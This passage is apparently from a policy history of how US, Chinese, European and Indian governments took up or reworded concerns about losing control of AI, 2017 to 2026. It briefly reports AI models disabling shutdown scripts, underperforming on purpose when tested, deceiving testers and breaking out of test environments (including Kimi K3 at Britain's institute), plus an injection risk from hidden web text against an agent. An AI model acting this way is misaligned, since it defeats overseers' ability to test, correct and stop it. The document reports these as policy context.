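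None of these laws concerned extinction, but the study suggests why the existential-risk frame did not immediately become partisan. Losing control of a machine was a new problem that neither party was identified with, and the best-known people warning about it were academics. The usual remedies were more contentious, because a licensing agency means a larger government. As late as May 2024, Mehlman and Perault saw alliances that crossed party lines. Two California members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Zoe Lofgren, both preferred existing agencies to a new one.

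### Vance in Paris and the renamed institutes

Biden's executive order combined safety tests for the largest models with measures on civil rights. The civil rights measures addressed the complaint that existential risk distracted from present harms, but they also tied the tests to a subject on which the parties already disagreed. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. By then, investors who disliked regulation, including Andreessen, were backing Donald Trump.

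On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and that when a large company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Speaking for the American government, Vance had combined the accelerationist objection with the one about company interest.

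Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained about regulation under the guise of national security, but kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

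On the four-stage scale, both governments stayed at the third stage, since each still paid people to examine advanced models. In its announcement, the British government clearly chose to focus on severe risks over present harms. Fear of extinction was probably not the reason, because the same ministers were trying to sound friendlier to industry.

### The fight over state laws

With no federal statute on AI safety, the industry's supporters and opponents in Washington fought over whether states could pass their own. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Republican leaders tried again to preempt state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding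 some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

The law most affected was Colorado's broad 2024 AI act, which was meant to prevent biased decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's law on catastrophic risk stayed in force.

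In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above the same size threshold as the three state laws. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After the November elections Trahan proposed changing it so that stronger state laws would survive.

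### Rival AI money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants one light national rule in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

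| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic, about half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Leading the Future's win rate means little because it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the PAC's candidates in competitive races lost, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million in September.

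The spending is further evidence against the idea that AI companies share one political strategy. Anthropic paid for the campaign to regulate its own industry, while the president of its main rival paid for the campaign against state regulation. Anthropic may expect to gain from regulation, but each group spent millions on defeating the other's candidates, which would be unlikely if the companies were acting as a cartel.

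Leading the Future backed candidates of both parties, but its donors' other gifts were more partisan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Democrats responded by campaigning against the AI industry. They won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their winning candidates in Texas and Ohio had talked about data centres, so the result is poor evidence that voters had accepted the existential-risk frame.

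### Republicans who accept the risk

Some Republicans took the danger seriously throughout. Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing with Richard Blumenthal in 2023, joined him again in September 2025 to introduce a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including for loss of control. In September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

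State Republicans often defended their own right to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed making AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who speak out. He withdrew the bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and to leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. In November 2026, governors of both parties asked Congress for a similar division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

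Party was therefore a poor predictor of who believed in the danger, though it better predicted who wanted a new agency or a binding rule. Not every politician the industry favoured rejected the subject. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary in June 2026. Seven weeks later, he introduced a bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful models.

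## How China adopted and reworded the risk, 2017 to 2026

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, points out that it covers human control over AI as well as cybersecurity and "content security". Jeffrey Ding translates it as "Safety/Security" in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A Chinese official can therefore discuss an AI system that escapes human control, a stolen password and a chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan under one heading. In English the two meanings have separate words, and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute when it moved from one to the other.

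In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for years ahead, promised "oversight systems" for AI *anquan*. The same sentence covers cybersecurity, and the rest of the passage covers food, medicines, workplace accidents and biosecurity.

Officials also mix the meanings in practice. In March 2026 they issued warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for its user without step-by-step instructions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden text on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and that OpenClaw might misread what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

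TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, contains the same mixture. It warns that a model may deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. On the same page it warns that attackers may get a model to produce "illegal information", and it later adds that bad training data can harm a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce such information too. In English-language safety research, alignment means getting a machine to pursue the goals people intended. In China illegal information includes a good deal of political speech, so aligning a model also means stopping it from criticising the Party. The framework also lists shortages caused by foreign export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI.

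### The people who carried the argument

CITIC Press, a state-owned publisher, brought out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Chinese in 2015 and Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020. Official language was much vaguer. In its AI plan of July 2017, the State Council called for the technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable", terms that could apply equally to other technologies. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles that encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped draft them.

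Zeng and two colleagues, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, became the best-known Chinese brokers of the idea. Yao won the Turing Award during a long career in the United States and moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Zhang ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, became president of Baidu, and then founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. All three knew foreign researchers personally and held positions that Chinese officials respected, which made them local champions of the kind Acharya describes.

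Zeng signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. That July he told the UN Security Council that there would be a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, shared Zeng's fear of losing control of AI but did not mention extinction. He compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such remarks published by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes both men.

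Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, does much of the routine work of connecting the two sides. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an affiliate of GovAI when it was still part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Concordia reports on Chinese policy in English and hosts a safety forum at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Bengio took part in 2026. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. Ng recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that influential people were arguing in 2023 that China did not care about AI risks. Concordia set out to test that claim. Its work depends on there being Chinese concern to report, so it has an interest in finding some, but it also publishes evidence to the contrary.

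### What the scientists agreed and what officials wrote

Between 2022 and May 2024, Chinese and Western participants held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI. The most important for this subject were the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose conveners included Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell. The scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

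At the Beijing meeting they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Six months later, TC260 published its original framework, the first official Chinese text with an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, summarises that scenario. The table compares the scenario with the red lines and the framework's third edition.

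| | Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | Never without explicit human approval | Future AI might replicate itself | "Recursive" self-improvement calls for vigilance |
| Seeking power | No AI should unduly increase its power | Future AI might seek external power | Models may take permissions and resources without authorisation |
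| Deception | No AI should mislead its designers or regulators about crossing the lines | Not part of the scenario | Models may deceive testers and hide their abilities |
| What is at stake | "Catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" | A contest with humans for control | The public's rights, national security, human survival |
| Remedy | Red lines that governments and developers enforce | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance and study of common norms on catastrophic risk |

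The officials' list of dangers is close to the scientists' list, but that is only moderate evidence of borrowing, because Western companies were publishing similar lists the same year. The overlap in people is better evidence. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, found that two scientists who worked on a Chinese government AI standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Western specialists.

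Officials dropped the outright prohibitions known as red lines. Framework 3.0 promises only to "actively study" norms for catastrophic risks, and it puts human survival at the end of a list that begins with the public's lawful rights. The scholar Wang Yingchun had already combined such concerns in a commentary on the 2025 edition for the internet regulator's website. China Daily reports that he saw the framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

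In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits when somebody prevents a disaster. The Chinese government first applied the term to AI itself in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In this new sense, the term supports China's argument that other countries should not restrict access to the technology.

### From a plan to a standard

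The next table follows the official texts in order and places each on the four-stage scale of adoption.

| Date | Text or body | Words on control | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Awareness |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI "always remains under human control" | Endorsement |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Unintended issues of control" | Endorsement |
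| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | None, but promises "oversight systems" | Institution, as a promise |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI might compete with humans for control | Endorsement |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity" | Institution |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Institution |
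| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" | Institution, with general duties for developers |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | "Measures to forestall loss of control" | Endorsement, by the head of state |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI may develop beyond human "foresight and control" | Institution |

Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the Chinese delegation arrived with a position of its own. Signing the declaration required little of China and gave it a place in a discussion that some Western politicians had wanted to hold without it. At the next summit, in Seoul, China did not sign the ministerial statement, which covered severe risks in more detail. It signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which was mostly about access and development. The Bletchley signature is therefore good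 evidence that Beijing wanted to take part, but weak evidence that it agreed with the other signatories about the danger.

Chinese scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, although MIRI dates its founding to June. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its emergence as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced AI. The association gave a recognised platform to researchers who accepted the existential-risk frame, and in July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference. But it is a network of existing institutions and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

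The 2024 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed AI that developed self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme case among social side effects such as job losses and high electricity use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that edition to a declaration of goals and principles. The 2025 edition added the risk of a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the 2025 text as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

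By 2026 the drafters could cite incidents, and Framework 3.0 has a box on models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems outside it. Appendices set out how to manage an AI agent. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, each agent should have an identity, as few permissions as possible and human approval for risky actions, and its operators should cancel its credentials when they retire it. The commentary compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

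The committee behind Framework 3.0 took some of its wording from the speech Xi had given two months earlier, in July (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*). Framework 3.0 copies, character for character, a passage about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that ends with keeping AI "always under human control". Most of its preface's opening sentence also comes from the speech. Any foreign influence on those phrases must have come earlier, since the words about human control were already in the 2023 initiative. The warning about self-improving AI is not in the speech, so it must have come from somewhere else.

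The framework is not law, but guidance that regulators can measure a company against during an inspection, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The same committee has issued an edition every September since 2024, and because the work is now a regular procedure, the later editions stand at the third stage. Progress to the fourth has been slow. The clause on AI that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new legal requirement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The May 2026 policy asks developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and to leave final decisions to users. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Tse told Reuters would be the first in the world.

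Chinese officials reversed Bostrom's claim that sovereignty is no excuse for ignoring an existential risk. OhmyNews reports that Framework 3.0 lists respect for national sovereignty, and the right not to be forced to take sides, among its criteria for trustworthy AI.

### What Chinese companies signed and did

In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance. They proposed a system for testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous answers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

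Alex Colville of China Media Project thinks this is a misreading, because the companies already knew what the state meant by the word. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values." Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

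Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock replies about the government's efforts and named no programmes. Alibaba's named some but also praised the state's work. Three answers are too few to show how often such censorship occurs, but they match what the standards require, so the companies are keeping their promises to the regulator about content.

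Their record on frontier risks is thinner. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, but it was not among the dozen companies whose policies METR counted in early 2025. The closest Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's policy is a risk framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

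Companies have done more since. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks, and Moonshot's curbs on cyberattacks by its Kimi models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in stages. These steps resemble those of American developers, but nobody outside the companies can enforce most of them.

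Tests by outside organisations were less reassuring. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the company did not answer Reuters' questions about it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia, which monitors leading Chinese and foreign models, found in May that protection against misuse was improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated.

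Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody can download and change them. Framework 3.0 concedes that users can strip the safety mechanisms from such a model and that its maker cannot repair every copy. A developer that fears losing control of its model would have good reason to keep the weights private. But open models can also help people recover from an accident. Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

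### Concern, diplomacy or control

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". MIRI's collection of quotations supports him, but MIRI selected only encouraging remarks, and it wants an international agreement to halt advanced AI, which would be pointless without China. Domestic documents are better evidence because they were written for Chinese engineers and officials. They described the danger more specifically with each edition, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website discussed a threat to human survival. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's seven top leaders, said something similar abroad. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

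Ding assumes in the comparison that everyone wants to accelerate, and Framework 3.0 likewise calls innovation the "first priority". The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A Chinese researcher told Sixth Tone that safety work had depended mainly on volunteers. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, a speaker said that Beijing had raised the subject but had not decided its position. The evidence is consistent with officials believing that loss of control is a real danger but ranking it below several others, whereas the existential-risk frame ranks it first.

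Others see China's talk of AI risk as mainly diplomacy. Melanie Hart, a former State Department adviser on China, told Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used earlier talks to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* that China has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments.

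Xi's speech gives them some support. Right after calling for human control, he objected to countries "overstretching" national security, a complaint that Fortune (2026) links to American restrictions on technology exports. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to MGR Online's *สี จิ้นผิง" จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก*. In September, asked about American researchers' warnings, the foreign ministry called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and for a leading role for the UN, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

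Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that Framework 3.0 was released at the opening of the yearly cybersecurity week. That schedule is enough to explain the date, which fell less than two weeks before Xi met Trump in Washington. Diplomacy also can't explain why the framework includes advice for engineers on cancelling an agent's credentials.

Colville thinks political control comes first. The rules that companies must satisfy before launching a chatbot support him, since these are mostly about content, while the passages on machines escaping control are mostly voluntary. The state can also delay a product when it wants to, as it did in 2023, when companies held back chatbots for months until the regulator had finished its rules on generative AI. But the government could already make chatbots avoid questions about Uyghurs, so it did not need the threat of self-replicating machines as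 an excuse. It seems more likely that officials added a new danger to a system built for censorship, because the system already existed and the word *anquan* covered both. The mandatory standard for agents will help test this. If most of its requirements concern what an agent may say, Colville will look right, but if developers have to prove that they can stop an agent, the officials' concern about losing control of AI will be harder to dismiss.

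## How Europe, India and African governments reworded the risk, 2018 to 2026

European officials, like China's, fitted the danger of losing control of AI into existing rules, putting it into product-safety law under the name "systemic risk". India's government, which hosted the fourth official AI summit in February 2026, left the danger out of the summit's declaration. Most African governments had rarely raised it.

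### What governments called AI risk before 2023

Governments wrote AI strategies for years before ChatGPT, and few of them dwelt on extinction. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) recorded how often 63 documents, which the US federal government listed as its key AI texts from 2016 to 2020, presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or geopolitics. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The "problem" officials mentioned most was how to obtain AI's benefits. They rarely mentioned the warnings of Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, although the press had covered both at length.

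Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, but often as a means to another end. For example, officials wanted the public to trust AI because distrust would slow its adoption. Schiff suggests that they took up an ethical aim more readily when engineers seemed able to meet it with a technical fix and when it did not threaten growth. The proportions are approximate because he did all the coding himself and read mainly documents from the executive branch.

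Kayser-Bril goes further and claims that American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks. That is not quite right for 2016, because a White House report from that October described a scenario with machines beyond human control and people "extinct at worst". The report advised that such concerns should have little impact on current policy. American officials had reached the awareness stage of the four-stage scale and chose not to move to the next.

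European discussion was similar. In Germany, between late 2017 and late 2019, politicians, interest groups and newspapers mostly connected AI with technology policy, business and education, and nearly as often with jobs. The European Commission's group of 52 experts, whose influence had encouraged Haydn Belfield, published ethics guidelines in 2019. The guidelines mentioned superintelligence in a footnote, as something that worried some people and that many others thought unrealistic.

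### From dangerous uses to dangerous models

The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on European rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, the maker checks a product against requirements before selling it, attaches a CE mark and answers to inspectors afterwards. The Commission had a legal reason to choose this model, because the treaties give the EU wide powers to set common rules for the European market but no general power to protect humanity from disaster.

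In product law the risk depends largely on what the product is for. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy duties on others, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and left most alone. An exam-marking tool and a spam filter built on the same model would fall into different classes. The scheme had no class for dangers from the model itself, or for a chatbot that people could use for almost anything.

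On 13 September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She followed it with measures that suited the Commission. She asked the Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, proposed a global scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers to help them build more AI.

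Kayser-Bril considers the speech a success for the industry, because the speaker praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted a few seconds after repeating the industry's warning. In the published text, she mentions those rules at the end of the passage on AI, well after calling for a binding law. The speech is good evidence that people in Brussels knew of the extinction statement, but weak evidence that it had persuaded any of them to give up on legislation.

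National governments were the bigger obstacle. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. They argued in a joint paper that the risk lay in the applications, not the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. France had a young company, Mistral, that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The governments' motive was probably commercial, but the Commission had made the same argument in 2021, when it chose to regulate uses of AI.

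Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It kept binding duties for the most capable models and left the details to a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented.

### The legal meaning of "systemic risk"

The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models. A risk has to meet three conditions:

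1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.
2. It has a significant impact on the European market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the many products that other companies build on the model.

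The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The American state laws set a threshold ten times as high, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would exceed the Act's threshold but not California's. A company can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

The definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses. It covers extinction only as an event with a significant impact on the European market. The examples in the Act's preamble are closer to the existential-risk frame. They include models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The preamble attributes that phrase to "international approaches", and it appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before the December deal. Few other cases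 of diffusion in this history are so clearly documented.

The Code of Practice followed in July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants commented on drafts by independent experts, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Under the final version, signatories have to assess four dangers in every model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
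- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources. Bostrom raised these concerns in 2014. An early draft also put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the final code includes it only among the broader types of risk that a company must consider. Critics who feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms could fairly cite this change, although the Act separately restricts many discriminatory uses.

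OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties another way. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

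The EU had therefore reached the fourth stage of adoption, legal obligation, with stronger penalties than any American state. But because the Act depends on a product reaching a market, it mostly leaves out models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, whereas California makes large developers assess the risks of internal use. Somebody who fears losing control of AI would worry about internal models at least as much as released ones, because a laboratory's most capable system is usually unreleased.

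### Seoul and Paris

The official summits after Bletchley moved in the other direction. The change is visible even in the titles of the first three summits' texts, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives in full.

| Summit | Text | Dangers it names | Endorsed by | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or problems of control | 28 countries and the EU | |
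| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity | Severe risks, including models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Mainly digital divides, concentrated markets and energy use | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
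| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | None directly | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farm fund | Nigeria, South Africa |

The Seoul summit's title listed safety alongside two other aims, but safety was still the main topic. The leaders' declaration called for more cooperation between national safety institutes, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), and companies made the commitments on safety frameworks described earlier. Governments also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described as a key next step for the summit series. Such thresholds would have given ministers a common standard for when a model is too dangerous.

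France organised the Paris summit around five topics: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became part of just one of them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris meeting, had warned that the summits' focus might drift. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI that week. The Paris statement only noted the voluntary commitments from the two earlier summits.

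Britain and the United States refused to sign the text, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said that it did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with national security, whereas Vance had complained of too much concern about safety.

### New Delhi

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain "safety" or "risk". Countries endorsed cheaper access to computing power, better training for workers, energy-efficient systems and the use of AI in science. The passage closest to the earlier summits' concerns, on "secure and trusted AI", gives greater economic benefit as a reason for building trust. Schiff had found the same reasoning in American documents from before 2020.

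India had named one of the summit's seven themes "Safe and Trusted AI" and another "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration they became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The declaration also does not use "inclusive" or "sustainable", the two adjectives in the Paris title. These changes would all have suited the Trump administration, which endorsed the text, but no public record shows who asked for them. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that its officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so the changes did not come from a last-minute bargain at the summit.

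Companies also made promises at New Delhi. These were about evidence on how people use AI and its effects on jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), whereas at Seoul companies had promised to say when they would stop. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments. It also reported that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape a technology dominated by a few American and Chinese firms.

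India had put access first since its 2018 national strategy, which used the slogan "AI for All" and focused on health, farming, education, cities and transport. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said there that governance had to give the Global South access to AI as well as manage rivalries, because poorer countries were short of computing power, skilled people, data and money. On this view, rules that slow the leading companies do little for a country whose main problem is that it can't afford their products.

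The Indian government acknowledged the danger. It had signed at Bletchley and announced a safety institute in January 2025. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks but state that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint. The campaign for responsible AI around the summit was aimed at users rather than at developers such as OpenAI. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours.

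Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked instead to the United Nations for enforceable standards. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as the threats to recognise, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*.

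Safety has returned to the programme for Geneva in a limited form. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as one of two priorities. Like the Commission in 2021, the Swiss government locates the danger in how AI is used, not in the model.

### One scientific report, several readings

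The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by more than 90 experts, came out shortly before the Paris summit. It was the closest equivalent to the panel von der Leyen had proposed, and it gave ministers from very different countries a shared base of evidence.

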